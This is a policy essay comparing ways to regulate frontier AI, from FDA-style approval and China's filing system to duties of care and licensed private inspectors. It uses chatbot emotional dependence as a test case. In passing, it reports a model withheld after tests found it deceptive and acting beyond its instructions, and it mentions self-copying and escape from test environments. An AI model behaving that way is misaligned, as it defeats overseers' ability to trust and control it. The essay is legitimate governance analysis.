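A developer can now release a new model when nobody knows whether it is dangerous, leaving the public or an enforcement agency to discover any harm. If approval were required, the developer would first have to make the case that the model is safe, and missing evidence would count against release. Hinton told the Guardian that companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. In principle, a regulator could apply that standard without first listing the possible harms.

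Supporters also see value in the delay before approval. During years of trials, a drug's unexpected effects appear among thousands of people under observation, before millions take it. Reports from other countries may also arrive in that time.

The AI Now Institute puts most weight on a third benefit, that a regulator's veto makes companies study their own products. It draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. The company holds the product and the records, so it can run studies that outsiders cannot. The FDA then publishes its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. AI Now contrasts this with red-teaming, in which the developer usually picks the tests and nobody has to show that the product works.

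Developers sometimes test their models and act on the results without a regulator. Entrepreneur reported that around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a new model after tests found that it was deceptive and took actions beyond its instructions. An opponent of approval could fairly cite this as a case where no agency was needed. With a regulator's veto, however, people who had seen the test results but had nothing to sell would make the decision, and the company could not reverse it if a competitor released something better.

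### Thalidomide

Hinton gives the example of thalidomide, a disaster he said taught us that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it". The American case is a good test of the arguments for approval, because the FDA kept the drug off the market without knowing about its worst harm.

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and women in many countries took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States under the name Kevadon. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Under the law at that time, the company could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days.

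Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found the application poor. The animal studies were too short, the data on how the body absorbed the drug were inadequate, and many of the reports from doctors read more like testimonials than research. In November she told Merrell that the application was incomplete and that the company had to supply more information. Each time Merrell resubmitted, the 60 days began again, and she found something missing. Merrell complained to her superiors and contacted the agency about 50 times.

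In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor whose patients had developed numbness and tingling in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell what it knew about nerve damage, and in May she complained that the company had known of the British evidence and had not been frank about it. Nerve damage was now her main worry, and it led her to ask about pregnancy. While working on malaria drugs during the Second World War, she had found that rabbit fetuses could not break down quinine the way adult rabbits could. If long use of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, she wanted evidence that it would not injure a fetus exposed for months, but Merrell had no good evidence either way.

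In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, linked thalidomide to a wave of babies born with shortened or missing limbs. Grünenthal withdrew the drug within days. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, published the same suspicion in the *Lancet* in December. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962, so the FDA never formally refused it. By the usual estimate, the drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, and *Certified Safe* puts the number in the United States at 17.

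Those 17 births suggest that a regulator should check a product before it is tested on people, not only before it is sold. Merrell had given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it called investigational use, and it needed no permission from the FDA to do so. Congress closed that gap after the disaster, so the approval process now starts before the first human trial. Congress also extended the agency's time limit for review from 60 days to 180.

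The thalidomide case strongly supports putting the burden of proof on the company. Kelsey could not have identified the harm, but gaps in Merrell's application were enough for her to withhold approval. The case gives much weaker support to the claim that requiring approval leads companies to discover the risks. Merrell could have studied the drug in pregnancy and had good commercial reasons to satisfy Kelsey, yet she learned about the nerve damage from a doctor in Scotland, and doctors in Hamburg and Sydney discovered the birth defects.

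### If the drug had been on sale nowhere else

The delay worked because people in other countries were taking the drug. If Merrell had been the only company in the world with thalidomide, Kelsey would still have raised her objections of November 1960, which concerned the quality of the file, but she would not have read about the nerve damage in a British journal. Merrell could have run longer animal studies and collected better reports from doctors, and she would probably have had to let the drug through eventually. Drug trials at the time did not routinely follow the babies of women who took part.

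Merrell's own tablets might have exposed the problem. They reached about 20,000 patients, some of them pregnant, and the limb defects were otherwise so rare that a few cases could have made an alert doctor suspicious. That would have been a terrible way to find out, but far better than finding out after the drug was released to the general public. A less distinctive harm, such as a small rise in miscarriages, could have gone unnoticed for years.

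A waiting period reveals harms only if some people use the product during the wait and others track what happens to them. When a developer releases its newest model in many countries at once, no country can learn from earlier use elsewhere, as the United States did from Germany. If an American agency kept the model off the market everywhere, the delay would prevent harm while it lasted, but the agency would learn little unless the developer also gave the model to a limited group of users and recorded the results, as drug trials do. The AI plans contain much more about tests on the model than about trials with users.

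### What a developer could prove

The FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for certain patients at certain doses, not whether it is safe in general. A general-purpose model has no comparably specific use, and the AI Now Institute observes that its maker is less likely to make a specific claim that anyone could test. *Certified Safe* tries to fill this gap with a deployment card, which would play the role of a drug label. For example, a model that only trusted employees could use would face fewer requirements about bias than one open to the public. This approach works for restrictions the developer can enforce, such as who has access, but less well for restrictions on what people ask the model to do.

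Hinton's demand for statistical evidence runs into a limit that is easy to calculate. Suppose a harm occurs with probability p each time someone uses a model, and testers try it n times without seeing the harm. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that at 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

so testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 clean trials, they can rule out a harm that strikes once in 1,000 uses. But if people used the model a billion times a day, a harm that struck once in 10 million uses would still occur 100 times a day, and ruling it out would take 30 million clean trials.

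AI has an advantage over drugs here because a computer can run 30 million trials and a hospital cannot. But the formula assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the testers would recognize the harm if they saw it. Drug trials meet the second condition fairly well because patients notice when they feel ill. An automated test of a model usually scores only the harms its designer specified, so it can miss others.

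Some regulators quantify overall risk. *Certified Safe* cites the FAA's rule for commercial space launches, which limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001, but acknowledges that nobody could calculate such a figure for a frontier model. For the vaguer requirements, it suggests that a developer could instead submit a structured argument like those engineers already use for submarines and railways. The developer would start from a claim such as "this model will not help an attacker", divide it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each, so that a reviewer could see which step is weakest.

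A structured argument still covers only listed dangers, and *Certified Safe* calls listing every threat a "deep" challenge, partly because several small failures can combine into a large one. The paper recommends asking the public and other agencies for ideas, commissioning studies of new risks, and relying on broad principles in the early years.

Shifting the burden of proof still leaves a problem. Kelsey could keep asking for more information because the application was bad. If the application were good, an agency with the same powers would have to either say what would satisfy it, which brings back the list, or refuse everything. The open-ended power to demand more information is still valuable, especially when an applicant is careless or something looks odd, but it depends on officials who are willing to use it under pressure, as Kelsey was.

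### China's filing system

China already has something close to an approval system for chatbots. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filing is not officially a license, but in practice a company cannot lawfully open such a service to the public without completing it. The administration had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

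The tests come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values" (which includes inciting subversion, but also promoting terrorism and obscenity), discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice.

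To pass, the company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The 5% limit is a sensible guard against a model that passes by refusing everything. Human reviewers must also check at least 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone, but officials also question models directly, as the Financial Times reported in July 2024.

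These tests measure what a chatbot writes. The document lists longer-term dangers for developers to watch, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but sets no pass mark for them. It has no test of what an agent does when it can run programs or log in to other computers. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so an escape from a developer's own test environment would fall outside the filing system. On this evidence, an approval agency can end up with precise standards for the harms its government cares about most and hardly any for the rest.

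Companies must still update their banned keywords at least weekly and their test questions at least monthly, which lets them keep up with new examples of the listed harms. The government has also added to the system since 2025. A national standard on the same subject took effect that November, and rules requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect in September. Also in September, TC260 published a second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which discusses loss of control and help with weapons but is only guidance and sets no test that a model must pass.

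Companion chatbots had been popular in China for years when, in December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI services that imitate human companions. The rules would require providers to watch for emotional dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human step in when a user talks of suicide. The 2024 list had mentioned harm to people's physical and mental health but had no separate entry for dependence on a chatbot.

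## The case for a government supervisor with flexible rules

China's regulator needed new rules for emotional dependence because its old ones covered only listed harms. Several proposals for AI would keep a public supervisor but give developers a duty broader than any list, so they could not defend themselves by saying that no rule mentioned the harm.

Emotional dependence is a good test case for these proposals. Suppose a general-purpose model passes every test the law requires. Six months after release, the developer's logs show that a few users in every thousand talk to it for most of the day, say they have stopped seeing friends, and become distressed when an update changes its manner. No rule or test covers this. The proposals would all address biological weapons, but they differ greatly on what the developer would have to do about these users and what the supervisor could do if the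 developer ignored the problem.

### A broad duty first, precise rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two ways of writing a legal duty. Under a rule, drivers must not exceed 70 miles an hour, while under a principle, they must drive at a reasonable speed. For AI, a rule might require developers to test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol, while a principle might require only that models be "safe and secure". Lawmakers decide what a rule requires when they write it. With a principle, the developer has to work out what is required, and the regulator then judges whether the developer did so properly.

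Schuett and colleagues would choose between precise rules and principles separately for each requirement. They ask how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. A precise rule about a poorly understood risk can easily miss it, or impose burdens for little benefit. Since the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and little is known about what conduct would reduce them, they recommend starting mostly with principles. Lawmakers could already write some precise rules, for example on what developers must report about their models.

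They expect the balance to shift toward rules as good practices emerge and regulators hire people who understand them. American nuclear regulation instead began with detailed rules and moved toward principles from the 1990s. The rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and many people thought they were too burdensome. But nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators know less than the companies they would supervise.

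Under this design, the developer might have to give the supervisor a structured argument, with evidence, that its model was safe enough to release. The logs would undermine that argument. The developer would have to investigate, decide what to change and persuade the supervisor that the change was adequate. The supervisor would have to decide whether dependence on this scale made the model unsafe, and it could order a correction if the developer's response was weak.

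A precise rule might follow later, such as China's draft requirement of a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Under the test that Schuett and colleagues propose, a regulator should impose this rule only if it has good reason to think that reminders reduce dependence. Otherwise companies may add the reminder and do nothing more about the problem.

Schuett and colleagues find the question about interests harder. They admit that the divergence between developers' interests and the public's could favor either approach, since a company may interpret a principle to suit itself or look for loopholes in a rule. Emotional dependence is an especially awkward case because the most dependent users may also be the most loyal customers. The proposal therefore relies on close supervision, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices.

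### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, focus more on whom the law should cover, and would apply it to large developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

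They argue that thresholds based on models go out of date too quickly. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computation on each question. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Training is also hard to define. A law would have to specify, for instance, whether to include failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

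Some dangers come from events at the company developing a model rather than from the model's properties. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, an insider might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A pill, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does.

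A chatbot that its developer keeps updating is more like the bank's product. Users might become dependent after a small change to its tone, with no new model to approve. Carpenter and Ezell found no settled answer to when a modified model becomes a new one, but a company-based law would depend much less on the answer. The law could require the developer to report regularly whether it had discovered dangerous new tendencies in any model it was training, storing or running, and how it had looked for them. It could also require the developer to report major decisions between those regular reports, whether or not the developer called the result a new model.

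The developer in the example would have to tell the supervisor about the dependence if the law defined dangerous tendencies broadly enough to cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the supervisor could then do. The options they describe range from disclosure alone to the licenses and constant inspections that nuclear plants face, with independent auditors and a chief risk officer reporting to the board in between. Under the lightest option, the supervisor could do little more than publicize the problem.

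One objection is that a developer could split itself into several companies, each below the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. They say they have no "very good answer" to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the limit. For example, a small firm could sell a companion app that runs on someone else's model and makes users emotionally dependent. A law designed for frontier risks would miss that firm, however broadly it defined harm.

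### Making the company search for risks

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, propose what they call management-based regulation, which fits unanticipated risks more directly. Each company must work out how its product could cause harm, adopt procedures to prevent that harm, check whether the procedures work, and revise them. It must document all this, and regulators or outside auditors may inspect the records. The regulator does not need to know every way the product might fail. The title contrasts a guardrail, which needs no further attention once it is in place, with a leash, which somebody must keep holding. Coglianese and Crum want the company's managers and engineers to keep managing the product's risks after release.

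Coglianese and Crum's discussion of social media is close to the dependence case. A law could require social media companies to anticipate harms such as mental health problems and to give users ways to report harms that emerge later. An AI developer with the same duty would have to monitor its users, and it would have records of when its staff first noticed the heavy users and what they did next. The supervisor could hold the developer responsible for failing to look, without first proving that the model had made anyone ill. If a company had a bad record, Coglianese and Crum would allow stricter measures, including requiring the regulator to approve the company's plan.

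They also accept some precise rules alongside the general duty. For example, the law might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks for instructions for self-harm.

The approach has worked in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in states that required companies to plan for preventing it, and less foodborne illness after food safety plans became compulsory. But factory managers already knew that toxic chemicals and bacteria were the problem. The studies are therefore good evidence that compulsory planning can reduce familiar hazards, but much weaker evidence that it would help a company discover an unfamiliar one.

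*Regulatory Markets* (2023) puts nearly all Western AI regulation until then, voluntary or compulsory, in this category. Europe and California now have working versions, and the two would treat emotional dependence very differently.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and to society as a whole. Widespread emotional dependence could fall under either, so a developer would at least have to consider it. If the developer judged the risk systemic, it would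 have to assess the risk, reduce it to a level it could justify, and explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. If it concluded instead that the problem was too small to count, the office would have to decide whether to challenge that judgment. Under the act, the European Commission can fine a company and, if necessary, restrict or recall its model.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident of a specified kind could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Emotional dependence harms people one at a time over months, so SB 53 would not require the developer to do anything about it. California, like China, dealt with this gap by writing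 another rule, a separate law on companion chatbots passed that October.

The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds itself, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. Those powers mainly affect which models the laws cover. If a harm isn't named in the law, Europe's open-ended duty to search for risks is more useful than a faster way to revise the threshold.

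### Amodei's aviation-style agency

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. He had earlier preferred laws that only required disclosure, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He changed his mind after the company's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models could do in cyberattacks.

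Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen the trouble with lists several times in its own voluntary safety policies. A company can end up spending 95% of its effort on requirements that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. He adds that a company can rewrite its own policy, but that legislation is much harder to change.

Yet his proposed agency would also have a list of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Outside evaluators would test models for these risks, and the government could block a model only because of them. Limiting the grounds for action to a short list helps provide the protection he wants against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

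Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework at the same time. It would cover companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would publish a report on the four risks at least every six months and notify the government of critical safety incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator with access to the full report and the most capable models would publish a review of the report.

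The agency could step in if a required report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a plan that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, whose evaluator could not block a release. (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a third arrangement in July, an industry-funded standards body, according to TechCentral.)

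None of this would help the dependent users. Their developer would have nothing to report, and the agency would have no grounds to act. Anthropic expects that the list of risks may need to change, but the yearly review it proposes would examine which developers the law covers, not which risks. However, the proposal would still allow state laws and lawsuits outside the federal agency's specific functions, so a state could regulate companion chatbots and an injured user could sue.

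David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. He predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The complaint about queues applies more to an FDA-style regulator than to Anthropic's framework. Under the framework's main option, a company publishes its results and the agency intervenes if it finds one of the listed violations, so most releases would not wait for a permit, though compulsory testing could still slow them down.

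### The duty of care in the Senate talks

In September 2026, Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill on AI safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms from a Reuters report. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a broad duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

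SB 1047 shows how such a duty might work. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and California's attorney general could have sued those that failed. "Reasonable care" does not specify any test, so a court asks what a sensible company would have done, given what it knew or ought to have known.

If the duty covered serious harm of any kind, it would suit the dependence case well. Once the pattern appeared in the logs, a sensible developer would investigate, and one that did nothing would risk breaking the law. The supervisor would not have to show that anyone had named the harm beforehand. But the reported draft covered only catastrophic risks, and Cruz described the work as about biological or nuclear threats. The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, Congress could remove a state's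 protection against emotional dependence without replacing it.

Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that Thune wanted a "light touch" and hoped to reintroduce the bill soon. Trump posted the same day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### Whether officials would abuse a vague duty

The American proposals that let the government block a model tend to limit that power to a few catastrophic risks. A supervisor who can act against anything "unsafe" can also act against a company that the president dislikes. Export controls forced Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026, and it took two weeks to get them back through a negotiation that the company said had no rules, protocol or playbook, TechCentral reported. The government used an existing trade law rather than a broad AI safety duty, but the episode shows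 why companies want limits in writing.

Schuett and colleagues concede that principles can lead to bias or arbitrary decisions. Principles also cost more to enforce, because officials have to judge each case on its facts, and they leave companies less sure of what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues reply that the few frontier developers are rich enough to cope with this uncertainty. They add that it is much easier to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate than to write detailed precautions for it. The argument about wealth will hold only as long as frontier development is limited to a few rich companies.

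Anthropic's framework offers several possible limits on the agency. The agency could be required to ask a court to impose any penalty, to treat equally capable models alike, and to act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of risk. Only the third limit would prevent it from dealing with an unlisted harm, so Congress could adopt just the first two, and the supervisor could then bring the dependence case to a judge. It would have to convince the judge that the harm was serious, which might take a long time, but that seems a reasonable burden if it lets officials pursue harms that no law has named.

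### Compliance on paper

A company might respond to a duty to manage risk by hiring people to write documents about managing risk. Precise rules do not solve this problem. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to pass emissions tests but pollute far more on the road.

Coglianese and Crum would have auditors examine the plans and require companies to keep updating them. Anthropic would add penalties for misleading statements and protection for employees who report problems. It also suggests that the government could assign highly rated evaluators at random, so a developer could not choose the most lenient one.

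These measures work best against lying and carelessness, and less well against a company that would prefer not to know whether its model is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law's obligations start only when a model shows a dangerous property, developers will have a reason not to look for one. Requiring every large developer to search removes part of that incentive, though a company can still search only where it expects to find nothing.

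A supervisor could check for this by asking for users' complaints and the figures on the heaviest users, then finding out whether anyone at the company had followed them up. At Ranbaxy's plant in Paonta Sahib, the FDA's inspectors found patients' complaints that nobody had investigated. An inspector at an AI company could likewise spot uninvestigated complaints without a theory of emotional dependence.

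### Who would staff the supervisor

Judging a company's reasoning takes more skill than checking whether it passed a fixed test. The Cato Institute, which generally favors less government, says that existing public institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks. Some politicians agree. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters in September that Congress was "not the expert on this subject", and said on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot, according to Kight and colleagues.

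The closest things to a trained staff are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American body in 2024. The American sum was 1% of the annual spending that would bring a single company under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law.

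Ball and Ramakrishnan would concentrate scarce officials on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. Schuett and colleagues regard hiring as urgent and would let regulators bring in independent specialists while they build up their own staff. They also want regulators to work closely with developers, who have most of the knowledge, though they recognize that this could lead to capture. A supervisor would need psychologists as well as experts in cyberattacks and biological weapons, because those experts could read a developer's logs and still not know whether users were in trouble.

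## The case for licensed private inspectors and industry-funded standards bodies

Most people who know how to test a frontier model work for AI companies or small private laboratories, and governments have trouble hiring them. Several proposals would therefore leave inspection to private bodies and have the government check those bodies.

Inspectors who depend on a developer's fees may treat that developer leniently. Even scrupulous inspectors may have no reason to report a danger not covered by the standard they were hired to check.

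### Private regulators competing to meet a public goal

The idea comes from *Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They set out an earlier version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2.

Under their plan, the government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits. Every car maker must hire one and obey its requirements, but can switch to another. One regulator might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot risky driving, while another might rely on written rules. The government audits the results and can revoke the license of a regulator whose customers have too many accidents.

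The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on safety, since each must achieve the result the government requires to keep its license. Hadfield and Clark expect the profits to attract investors and engineers who will invent better ways to check AI. They think governments are bad at that kind of invention, and that AI companies do it mainly for their own purposes.

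The plan also covers the risk that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. After a set date, every frontier developer would need a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm. Nobody knows exactly how to measure this risk, so the license would at first depend on the general principle that the firm's tests must justify "high confidence" that the model would not make a biological attack easier. A government panel of experts would decide what that meant and could add specific measures as it learned more.

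Private regulation is attractive for a poorly understood subject because investors can back several methods at once. Hadfield and Clark add that engineers who have built AI systems could start firms to regulate them, bringing knowledge that officials lack. They think this would help keep regulation from fixating on a few politically prominent risks, because a firm could make money by working on a problem that developers and officials would rather ignore. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which draws heavily on their work, likewise treats competition between private bodies as a way to discover how to govern AI.

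The argument works well for unknown causes of a known harm, but less well for unknown kinds of harm. If the government counts road accidents, a private regulator gains by preventing any of them, including those with causes nobody had thought of. But if self-driving cars also turned out to damage their passengers' hearing, the accident rate would not reflect it, and a regulator that made its customers fix the problem would impose a cost on them that its rivals did not.

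Catastrophes are also too rare for the government to judge inspectors by their results. Suppose the customers of a good inspector would cause a catastrophe once in 500 years on average, and those of a bad inspector once in 50. The chance of a decade without one is

(1 − 1/500)¹⁰ ≈ 98% for the good inspector, and (1 − 1/50)¹⁰ ≈ 82% for the bad one.

Ten years without a serious accident would give the government very little evidence about which license to revoke. The panel of experts is a sensible response, but the panel would have to judge the inspectors' methods, so the government would still need many of the skills it was hoping to buy. Hadfield and Clark accept that the plan would ease the government's hiring problem but not end it.

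They also warn that competition could fail if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI, because each private regulator needs several customers and must be at risk of losing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier. That might support two or three inspectors, which would leave little competition to discover new methods.

### The versions proposed in 2026

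Five American schemes from 2026 give private bodies some of the work of overseeing AI. In July, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a mostly industry-funded standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury had helped develop a similar plan, in a story carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). On July 23, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the House. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September. That month, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), by the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, proposed a standards board modeled on those that govern accounting.

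| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses the inspectors or board | What they check | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Mostly the AI industry | Not specified | Dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and signs of deception | Nobody at first, later the standards body |
| Treasury plan | Undecided in July | Undecided in July | Undecided in July | Undecided in July |
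| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer, from a list the Commerce Department licenses | Safeguards against defined catastrophic risks | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| California | The company under assessment may pay | The company, if it wants an assessment | Risks that the inspector's own methods cover | Nobody |
| Gadinis | In accounting, a foundation pays the board | In accounting, regulators can veto board members | Whether developers followed a written standard | Accounting boards have no such power |

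Hassabis would base the standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. Brokerage firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States, which would make the standards body a private approval agency.

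Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every three months. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. He expects "unknown issues that will only become clearer over time" and says the body could adapt as people identified new risks. He does not say who would be responsible for looking for them.

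The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly welcomed the plan, TechCentral reported. Amodei instead wants a government agency that could block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to the voluntary start, saying that international standards bodies in finance had worked because countries or firms that ignored them faced real penalties.

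The Treasury plan was much vaguer. Its standards body would report to the SEC, and both Wall Street and the AI industry would help set the safety standards. In July the White House was still reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not seen it. Fortune (2026) noted that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations, which may explain why a stock market regulator would supervise AI.

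The FRONTIER Act is closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea. The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", or verifier. The government would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. To get a license, a verifier would have to propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them up to date.

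The verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at least every six months. It could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. Fathom, which supports the bill, says this design avoids fixing one testing method in law. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for the same reason.

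California's scheme is weaker. The law, SB 813, doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, and it gives the state until January 1, 2028 to decide who qualifies as one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Earlier drafts included a state commission and would have required the state to write minimum safety standards. Amendments in August removed both, and BSA, a software industry group, approved of the change. The main incentive left for developers is that a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence if someone sues over a harm.

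The second law covers auditors who check compliance with California's AI laws. The state must open a register for them by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell these audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California had only passed laws for registering inspectors when Gadinis wrote in September that it had "registered the inspectors".

### Why Gadinis wants the standard-setter outside government

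Gadinis's argument starts with the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025, Trump removed two Federal Trade Commission members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner early only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the court held that this protection was unconstitutional. The vote was 6 to 3, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026).

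The decision in *Slaughter* overturned a 1935 precedent and lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Her reading of *Slaughter*, as Talking Points Memo reported it, covers any agency that carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, so it would apply to an AI regulator.

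Congress could still give an AI agency a board of experts with long terms. But the president could fire them for blocking a friend's model, or for refusing to block an enemy's. A body like FINRA would have the same problem one step removed, because the president could fire the SEC commissioners who supervised it. (Gadinis says the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official, while Bloomberg said the SEC. His objection applies either way.)

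He therefore wants the people who write AI standards to work outside government. He argues that developers already have many of the processes this would require. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and in the spring of 2026 four developers gave METR, an independent evaluator, a month of access to unreleased models. In his view, the industry still lacks a common written standard and outside auditors to check that companies follow it.

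Accounting had a similar problem. In 1973, professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. Gadinis describes it as a "club" for its first 25 years. Then the SEC refused to recognize its standards unless it changed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. The board's full-time members had to leave their firms, and a foundation they did not control paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The United States has a separate board with a similar design.

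The history supports Gadinis on how to make a board independent, but it also shows how much such a board depends on the government. The committee reformed because it wanted something from the SEC. American companies follow the American board's standards largely because the SEC recognizes them, and a president who controls the SEC could have it withdraw that recognition. The president could not fire the members of a private AI board, but the government would still decide whether the board's standards had legal force.

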